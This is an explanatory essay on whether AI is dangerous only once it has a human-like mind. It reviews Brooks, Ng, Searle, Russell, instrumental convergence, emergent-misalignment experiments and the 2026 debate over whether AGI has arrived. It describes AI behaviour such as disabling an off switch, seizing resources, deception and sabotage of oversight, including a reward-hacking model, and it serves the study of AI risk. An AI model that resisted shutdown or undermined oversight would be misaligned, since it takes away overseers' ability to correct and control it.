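# Whether human-level AI is a present danger or a future one

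## The argument that machines are harmless until they have human-like minds

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people use their minds for, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. People who disagree about its dangers often disagree about when the danger starts. One common view is that the danger lies entirely in the future, because a machine can turn on people only if it has a mind something like theirs, and nobody has built such a machine.

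The best-known statements of this view came from Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng. Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba floor cleaner, advised worried readers to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a November 2014 essay carried by the website Robohub. Ng had helped start the Google Brain research project and was by then chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said that hundreds of years from now people may have colonised Mars and be dying of its pollution, and the problem will be pressing, but today it is "just not productive to work on that". He made the point more briefly in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a written answer for the website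 Quora, saying that nobody has even landed on the planet.

Brooks and Ng were responding to a burst of public alarm. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had also issued warnings. Brooks and Ng built AI systems for a living, and much of their confidence came from knowing how little those systems could do.

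### What AI could do in 2014 and 2015

Most commercial AI of the period used supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, such as an email and the label "spam", and then produces outputs for new inputs. Ng told Harris (2015), in *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from this one technique, and he cited its narrowness as a reason to think the talk of killer robots was overblown.

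Within those limits, the results were very good. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a set of neural networks that Microsoft researchers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The system had five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong on 4.94% of the test pictures. The published figure for a human was 5.1%, based on one well-practised annotator who worked through 1,500 images. Despite beating that figure, the researchers warned that machines still made obvious mistakes in cases that people find trivial. Their own system missed 38% of the pictures whose correct label was "spotlight".

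*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described a Google system that wrote captions for photographs. It scored 59 on one collection of pictures, compared with about 69 for humans, on a measure of how much its wording overlapped with captions written by people. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from DeepMind, applied a single learning method, with the same settings, to seven video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and it learned by trial and error which moves raised the score. It beat a human expert on three of the seven games. Unlike a spam filter, it learned to pursue a goal, though that goal was only a higher score in a game.

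These are all examples of narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at one kind of task. Ng liked to give examples of its limits. He asked whether a computer could work out what to do if a caller told a phone to ring Carol at one number and then corrected the last digits mid-sentence. He also pointed out that programs for translating between English and Chinese had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that humans must learn in some quite different way, and that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work a person can, would need new ideas. Many writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

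Brooks drew his examples from the robots he had sold. A Roomba circles over a patch of carpet while its sensors pick up the sound of dirt, and it slows down before it reaches an obstacle. It has no concept of people and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from his later company Rethink Robotics, stops and backs off when it bumps into someone, but it does not connect the person in its way with the person who trained it.

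### What a malevolent machine would need

From these limits Brooks worked out what was missing. A machine that could be evil towards people, and succeed at it, would need four things:

- intent, by which he meant wants and overarching goals of its own;
- a direct understanding of the world;
- dexterous hands or other tools, good enough to out-manipulate people;
- an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them.

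Brooks thought the deep learning of the day supplied neither the understanding nor the intent. A network that can pick out cats in videos does not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It cannot explain how it knows what it knows, or work out what would follow if that knowledge were false. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences, but Brooks thought no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it.

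Faster computers alone would not close the gap either. Brooks pointed out that people had been flying winged machines for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do, by working out the mathematics of stalling. Each ability on his list would take harder innovations than that, and he expected all of them together to take centuries.

Three of the four items on the list are abilities. The fourth, intent, concerns the machine's goals, and the argument depends mostly on it, because the worry Brooks dismissed as fear-mongering was about AI that is "intentionally evil to us".

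Other defenders of the view name different traits that machines would need before they became dangerous. Ng spoke of sentience and consciousness, and he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to a sentient machine or to one that controls the human race. Two years later, in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he spoke instead of generality, saying that the recent projects were specialised and that general intelligence is what makes people picture robots enslaving them. The philosopher John Searle made consciousness a strict condition. In his review of Bostrom's book, he argued that people need fear a malicious motive only if it is real, that it cannot be real without consciousness, and that computers have no beliefs or desires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the safety of future AI, quoted the review in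 a January 2015 reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

Intelligence and the capacity to feel are separate properties. One can at least imagine a machine that does all of a scientist's work and feels nothing, or one that feels something and is no more intelligent than a lizard. The phrase "human-like mind" covers both properties, and the argument is hard to assess partly because its defenders use the phrase to mean different things.

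### The argument in four steps

With that looseness left in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Malice needs a human-like mind.
2. No machine has a human-like mind.
3. So malicious AI is not a present danger.
4. Once people can build such a mind, the danger becomes real.

Step 3 follows from the two before it: if malice requires a certain kind of mind and no machine has one, then no machine is malicious. Step 4, that machines would become dangerous if they gained that kind of mind, is a separate claim that doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The optimists mostly grant it in passing. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a San Francisco conference, where he again admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry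 about.

The idea that the danger lies ahead is much older than this exchange. In about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that machines would eventually take control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that as machines grew more capable, the machine dominance that the writer Samuel Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer".

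The argument depends heavily on the word "malicious" in step 3. Malice is wanting to harm someone, as opposed to harming them by accident or as a side effect. Discussions of AI risk distinguish malicious AI from two other sources of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool for their own bad ends, so the malice is the user's. Even Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a hospital might tell a scheduling program to shorten waiting times, and the program might do so by turning away the patients who would take longest to treat, even though neither the hospital nor the program wishes them harm.

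Step 3 rules out malice in the machine but does not address misuse or misalignment, which much of the current debate is about. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report, sorted the feared catastrophes into two broad groups: a superintelligence that keeps improving itself comes to control people, or a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon. Using AI as a weapon is misuse, while the loss of control might involve either malice in the machine or misalignment without malice.

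### Two opposite conclusions

People who accept all four steps still draw opposite lessons from them. It helps explain why if we treat how bad a danger would be and how soon it would come as separate questions. MIRI compared this to expecting quantum computers to upend computer security quickly once they exist, without believing they will exist soon. It complained that critics had mistaken warnings about how bad the danger would be for predictions that it was about to happen. Searle had described Bostrom as warning of an impending apocalypse, though Bostrom was less confident than the AI researchers he cited that human-level AI would arrive early.

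Those who would leave the matter alone think the timing decides it. If human-like minds are centuries away, they argue, working on the danger now takes effort from other problems. Brooks called the worry an immense waste of time. Ng thought it did harm, because fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" while job losses, a nearer problem, got too little attention.

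The opposite camp starts from how severe the danger could be. Its members had gathered in Puerto Rico in the first days of 2015 for a closed-door conference. *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015) reports that Musk spoke there about an "intelligence explosion", a runaway leap in the ability of AI. This camp did not need to think that human-level AI was close, because its concern was lead time, the time needed to prepare for a danger before it arrives. MIRI replied to Brooks that making such a system safe would probably take longer than making it work, and that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive.

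The disagreement has lasted longer than the technology that prompted it. In September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had earlier put the chance of AI causing extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. He also accused the industry of stoking the fear to win publicity and shape regulation, but that accusation is about motives and neither supports nor weakens the four steps.

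That same month Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. According to Veiga, his reason was that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. (An agent is an AI system that takes many steps by itself to finish a task, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.) Amodei's case for acting now was that the danger is imminent, whereas MIRI could accept Brooks's timeline of centuries and still want to start immediately.

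### Where each step could fail

It may be true that malice requires a human-like mind, but this does little to show that machines without one are harmless. If a machine can do great harm because it is misaligned or because someone misuses it, then a lack of malice doesn't guarantee safety, and malice, the subject of the argument's first step, is the wrong thing to look for.

The second step, that no machine has a human-like mind, was based in 2015 on programs that labelled photographs and played Atari games. AI has changed a great deal since then, and whether the claim still holds depends on what counts as human level and who measures it.

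Step 3 is the easiest to check against events because it is about the present. If AI systems have already done serious harm, or tried to, then "not a present danger" needs at least a qualification, whether or not those systems have an inner life.

According to the fourth step, the danger starts when people can build a human-like mind. It could start earlier, with a lesser ability such as skill at breaking into computers, or later, if a machine with a human-like mind still lacked the hands and tools on Brooks's list. Some developers and governments expect particular abilities to matter more than overall likeness to a human. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance at which a developer or government must add safeguards or stop.

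The two practical conclusions can be wrong even if all four steps are right. Leaving the matter alone is safe only if human-level AI will take longer to arrive than preparation takes, and only if people would recognise the danger early enough to begin. Preparing now also has a weakness, which was Ng's actual complaint about Mars. The problem was so far away that he did not know how to do any useful work on it.

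## Whether a machine needs malice or a human-like mind to be dangerous

In his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, John Searle carefully defends the argument's first step, that malice needs a human-like mind. Most people who have replied to Searle do not dispute that step but question whether it matters for safety.

### Searle's argument from consciousness

Searle based his case on the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook for matching symbols. Readers outside think they are corresponding with a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand the symbols it processes either, however good its program.

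In the review, Searle extended this point from understanding to motives. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was not conscious of playing chess, so in his view it did not literally play. He granted that for many purposes this makes no difference, since nobody minds whether the computer flying an aeroplane is conscious. But he made an exception for malice. MIRI quotes him on a machine's malicious motive: "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real."

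In a later exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that a conscious mind contains information whether or not anyone observes it, while a book, a computer or a temperature gauge contains information only because conscious people can read it there. By the same reasoning, a computer's "goal" would be a description that people apply to it.

Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, sympathetically restated Searle's argument and added that a mouse can feel fear and desire while a laptop cannot, so consciousness does not seem to arise simply from enough information processing. Levine inferred that the best computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against people. In his view, a computer would not object if programmers changed its instructions to keep humans in charge, because it wants nothing.

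The premises don't support that inference. A program with no feelings about its instructions may still carry out one instruction in a way that stops anyone from giving it another.

### Why behaviour is enough for danger

*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) argues that Searle was wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google, for example, worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without first determining whether they were conscious.

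In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Olle Häggström argues that Searle's Chinese room argument, even if correct, does not rule out such an uprising. Computers might have no real desires, only "z-desires" (the z is for zombie), which are structures in the program that produce the behaviour a desire would produce. A chess program that tunes itself by playing huge numbers of games against itself may develop a marked tendency to double its rooks on the c-file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. Its opponent faces the same two rooks whether the program desires them there or only z-desires it. Häggström sees no reason why a far more capable machine could not form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same unsupervised way.

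Bostrom had left consciousness out of his case. According to MIRI, he calls his book's definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he disagrees with Searle and says he thinks a machine could have true intentionality, but that the question seems irrelevant to the book. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly proposed measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He reasoned that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. A reader quoted Chalmers's proposal in reply to *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), an online forum post that asked whether Searle had undermined work on AI risk.

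Software has already done expensive damage without any motive. In 2012 defective code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. MIRI cited the case as an example of algorithms efficiently doing something their programmers had not intended.

These replies leave open the possibility that a machine must be conscious to plan well enough to be a threat. MIRI conceded that nobody could rule this out, and Searle leaned towards it when he wrote that little cognitive activity is possible without consciousness. But he was writing about Deep Blue, which won at chess even though he held that it wasn't conscious. As Häggström points out, Searle had also admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. He therefore could not argue that a lack of consciousness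 limits what machines can do.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also thought the machine's mind didn't matter, but he drew a less alarming conclusion. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, he imagined cheap 3D-printed assassination drones and thought it made no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or a self-directed AI sent them out. He argued that people should control the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that talk of autonomous algorithms distracts from that. This is a good argument for controlling drones, but it works less well against a capable AI planner, which could look for another tool once people had locked the drones away.

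### Russell's alternative: an objective that leaves something out

*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell's short reply to Brooks and others, attributes the danger to competence rather than malice. Russell was worried about machines that are very good at choosing actions that score well on an objective people specified, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". He saw two problems with such machines. The objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to write down, and a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and gain resources because both help it complete its task.

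He put the first problem in mathematical terms. Suppose a system optimises over *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

An example with two variables shows how this happens. An optimiser chooses a factory's output and its emissions, *e*, which can be anything from 0 to 10. Dirtier production allows more output, so output can be at most 5 + *e*. Suppose that people value each unit of output at 1 and avoiding each unit of emissions at 2. The table shows what the optimiser chooses when its objective includes no penalty for emissions, too small a penalty, or the right one.

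| Charge per unit of emissions | What the optimiser maximises | Emissions chosen | Output | Value to people (output − 2*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + *e* | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 5 + 0.5*e* | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | 5 − *e* | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With no charge, each extra unit of emissions adds a unit of output, so the optimiser raises emissions to 10. This involves no malice, since the sum it maximises leaves out the harm from emissions. With a charge of 2, each unit of emissions subtracts more than it adds, so the optimiser sets *e* to 0. In the middle row, the designers included a charge for emissions but set it too low, and the outcome is exactly as bad as with no charge.

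Russell's qualification "often" is needed because the optimiser has a reason to push the neglected variable to an extreme only if doing so keeps increasing output. It would have no reason to raise emissions if dirty production gave no more output than clean production, or to go beyond *e* = 4 if the gains ran out there.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so its optimisation would not yet have converged.

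They illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. Sharing resources equally gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement quality gives those two about 7.1 each and, if the floor is zero, leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, so the designers would see good results before bad ones.

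A low minimum need not be a disaster, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level, however low, provided that the neglected attributes have far enough to fall and that the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. (Roughly, the second condition means that an unlimited gain in one attribute cannot make up for an unlimited loss in another.) This result depends on the objective staying fixed. In the same model, people can end up better off if they can revise the objective at intervals as they see the results.

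### Whether danger grows with competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extended this reasoning to catastrophe. They studied objectives that score outcomes rather than ones that score actions directly, such as copying what people do. Most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and they asked what would change that.

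One argument compares two robots. The first is a humanoid controlled by an untrained network. It knows nothing about the world or human wishes, so it falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second is superintelligent and knows the world well, but maximises an objective unrelated to human wishes. It rearranges things into some state that scores highly and may look nothing like the world people live in. In this argument, an outcome is catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold somewhere between those two outcomes. Under the argument's conditions, virtually any fixed objective based on outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

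Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A coding agent acting at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The proof also shows that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

The agent in the proof knows its environment and finds the best possible policy, which no existing system does. So although the result implies that danger increases with ability, the opposite of what step 1 would suggest, it doesn't establish how much ability is too much. The agent causes harm even though nothing in the model corresponds to hatred or an inner life.

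Stuart Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* reports an objection from Brooks, who thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans gave it, yet fail to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that the program may understand this perfectly well, but if the problems involve things its objective omits, knowing about them won't change its plan. This seems right for a system that maximises a fixed objective. Brooks's point is more convincing for a system that treats instructions as evidence of what people want and uses its understanding of people to fill in what the instructions leave out. Russell would probably welcome such a design, since he wants to replace the fixed-objective one himself.

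### Why many goals lead to the same sub-goals

Russell's account comes closest to the film version of AI in his second problem, that of systems staying switched on and gaining resources. Steve Omohundro had earlier described such tendencies as "basic AI drives", and Bostrom made them central to his book. The idea, usually called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals favour some of the same intermediate steps.

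Suppose a machine will certainly finish its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 80% of the time. If it disables the switch, and doing so lowers its chance of success by 5 percentage points, it succeeds 95% of the time. Any system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch. The machine doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, and the same conclusion applies to other goals because the calculation doesn't depend on what the task is.

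A machine could also compete with people for resources without malice. Bostrom's examples of final goals include harmless-sounding ones such as making paperclips and counting grains of sand. More materials, energy and computers would help with both, and so would removing anyone likely to interfere. MIRI compared this to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors extinct without hating them, by being better at seizing limited resources.

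Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook at the time, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought that people who feared machines would want to dominate them were projecting human nature onto machines. LeCun said that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker said the fear attributes a "parochial alpha-male psychology" to machines. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped humans that way, and engineers don't have to give machines the same drive.

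The two camps agree on much of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is very close to Pinker's premise. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing certain addresses because it has become a better driver. The camps disagree about what follows. MIRI replied to Pinker that unrelated final goals can still have closely related sub-goals. So even if Pinker is right that no machine will seek power for its own sake, a machine with some other goal can still have a reason to acquire power.

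The convergence argument also needs more assumptions than Russell's phrasing suggests. He wrote that people can no more switch off a superintelligent machine than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares. But anyone could switch off AlphaGo itself. It was far better than any human at Go but didn't resist shutdown, because its objective and its model of the world covered only the board. LeCun is correct that skill alone produces no drive to survive. A system has a reason to avoid shutdown only when it plans about a world that includes its own off switch, has some means of affecting the switch, and has an objective that gives no credit for allowing shutdown. Even then, disabling the switch may not be worthwhile. If the chance of shutdown in the example were 2%, the system would lose more than it gained by disabling the switch.

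None of those conditions requires a human-like mind. They fit an agent with a broad task and access to the computers it runs on much better than they fit a chess program, so LeCun's reassurance weakens as developers build more such agents.

### Hostile talk from a narrow bad habit

LeCun's "unless we build these emotions into them" also assumes that developers know what they are building in. A 2025 result from Jan Betley and colleagues makes this doubtful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious-sounding answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

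Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its limits in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They asked their models 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training models to give wrong advice on health, law, personal finance or car maintenance produced a stronger effect than training them on bad code. When a model trained to give bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank. The models trained on bad code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to steer users towards harm.

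The rates depend heavily on the set-up and the scoring. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) says that in Betley's work, another AI model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues, who used a stricter grader, cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and were coherent 99% of the time.

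Other mixtures of training data produce almost no misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six small models whose training examples were half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. Only one of them, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, showed a significant effect, at 18%. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were wrong. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce its misalignment to 0.1%.

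### Four explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas, which are characters the model learned from its original training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, the misalignment faded. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. On this account, a villain or a sarcastic joker is the sort of character who would give bad advice, so training a model on bad advice strengthens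 the whole character, and the model takes on the rest of that character's behaviour too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been behaving well. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

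A second explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that developers trained in earlier. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for this, citing changes in a model's internal structure after training on insecure code. It can hardly be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

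A third account is that the model becomes worse at playing any character consistently. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente gave models questionnaires to answer in various roles. The models with harmful fine-tuning chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers in the same role varied more from one attempt to the next. These models do not seem to have settled into a single well-defined villain. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be or whether that character explains all of the model's behaviour.

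Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They think talk of an evil persona is mostly anthropomorphism. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to the harmful training examples in the model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. Neither distance nor format should matter so much if the model had simply become evil.

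They also instructed ordinary models to act evil and found that distance predicted almost nothing, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely across the four models. It was −0.66 in one, as strong as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. The grading was also rough, since the AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. The experiments are good evidence against a wholesale switch to an evil character, but they are compatible with a weaker persona account, in which a villainous character comes out more strongly on some prompts than on others.

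### Malice, imitation or neither

If Searle is right, these models cannot want anything, so they cannot want to harm anyone. But even if a machine might have something like wants, the evidence for malice is weak. A wish to hurt people should not depend on whether the training examples looked like advice or like code, and it would be strange if such a wish disappeared after 120 examples of good programming. The models in these experiments were also mostly answering questions, and talk of ruling the world is poor evidence of a plan to do it.

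Imitation explains the behaviour better than malice does. The features that control it respond to fictional villains and sarcastic narrators, and the phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some OpenAI models before they gave a bad answer. Li and colleagues would say that "neither" is closer, since a model that extends its training to similar prompts need not be playing a character. Experiments have not yet shown whether imitation or this extension of training is the better explanation.

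The result casts some doubt on the idea that malevolence must wait for a human-like mind. Brooks expected intent to take centuries of hard innovation, but a model learned to imitate malicious speech passably from a few thousand examples of bad code, apparently because human writing already contains villains to imitate. Imitation could be enough to do damage. A model that acts like a villain while it has access to a bank account or a company's servers could steal money whether or not anything inside it wished anyone harm.

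The opposite case may be more worrying. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test for malicious answers, so anyone who checked only for malice would have judged it safe, yet it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

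## How to tell whether AI has reached human level

In 2015 the argument's second step, that no machine has a human-like mind, hardly needed defending. In February 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego wrote in the journal Nature that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Critics disagreed, in Nature and elsewhere. Both sides were looking at the same large language models, so much of the dispute is over what human level means and what would count as evidence of it. Neither side tries to settle the separate question of whether the models feel anything.

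### Which humans, and which tasks

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, and around 2007 Ben Goertzel was using the term to mean the opposite of narrow AI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares several later definitions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses the term for AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A Google DeepMind team compares AI with people who are skilled at each task. It calls a system "competent" AGI if it matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI if it matches the 90th percentile. OpenAI uses an economic standard, under which AGI must work largely on its own and do most paid work better than people can.

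Whether AI counts as human-level depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. A model that wins a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad beats almost anyone picked at random, but Todd points out that employers hire specialists. In early 2026, when GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's newest model, Todd concluded that AI met none of the prominent definitions. The DeepMind team's 2025 update put AI at the "emerging" level, one step below "competent".

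### The case that AI is already there

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, which is close to Hinton's definition. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator lacks it however well it calculates.

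Much of their case consists of rejecting demands that no human could meet. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the essay, lists four: a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does, or exceed human ability. It does need breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning more than superficial performance in each.

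The essay then sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, including passing the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took the OpenAI model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The second tier, expert level, requires olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third, superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and note that most people never reach the third.

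These tiers consist entirely of behaviour. Chen and colleagues defend that choice on the grounds that people infer each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They see no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

The essay answers some objections better than others. Critics say that language models need far more examples than a child does, and the essay replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but the slow master keeps learning after the ten years, while a model stops when its developers finish training it. To the objection that AI lacks a body, the essay replies that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that demanding motor skills is a human-centered bias. The philosopher Daniel Story,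 commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, found this puzzling, since the essay had itself defined general intelligence by what humans can do.

### Whether it matters how the answers come about

The philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table listing every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply beside each. The machine would pass any test of conversation up to that length, but Block argued that the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who filled in the table.

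No one could build the table, because 100-word questions drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words would require 10³⁰⁰ entries, and the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant to his conceptual claim that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but it leaves open how likely it is that a machine small enough to build gives good answers without any intelligence. A model has no room to store a reply to every question, so it must work out replies to new ones, which is much closer to thinking than looking up answers is. Maudlin also said that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but that assumes the conclusion he was arguing for.

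Maudlin's better argument is that an observer who knows that engineers built a system to produce human-sounding text should demand more evidence from it than from a person. In the same way, a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree should stop trusting that glance after learning that factories make convincing fake fruit. This seems right, at least for essays and small talk, since the training text contains millions of examples of both. The argument is weaker for a problem whose solution was not in the training text.

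In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus support Maudlin's suspicion with an experiment on judging news outlets. People and language models rated the reliability of the same sources under the same conditions, and their verdicts often matched. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models issued confident verdicts even when told the matter was uncertain. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed this large difference in how people and models reached them. The difference was still visible in behaviour once the researchers also looked at confidence, so the experiment is better evidence for testing behaviour more thoroughly than for giving up on behavioural tests.

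In a further reply in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes when only the human mind is one. Engineers know that a language model works by learning statistically to predict the next piece of text. In Vannacci's view, that mechanism is enough to explain the model's behaviour without adding understanding. Establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

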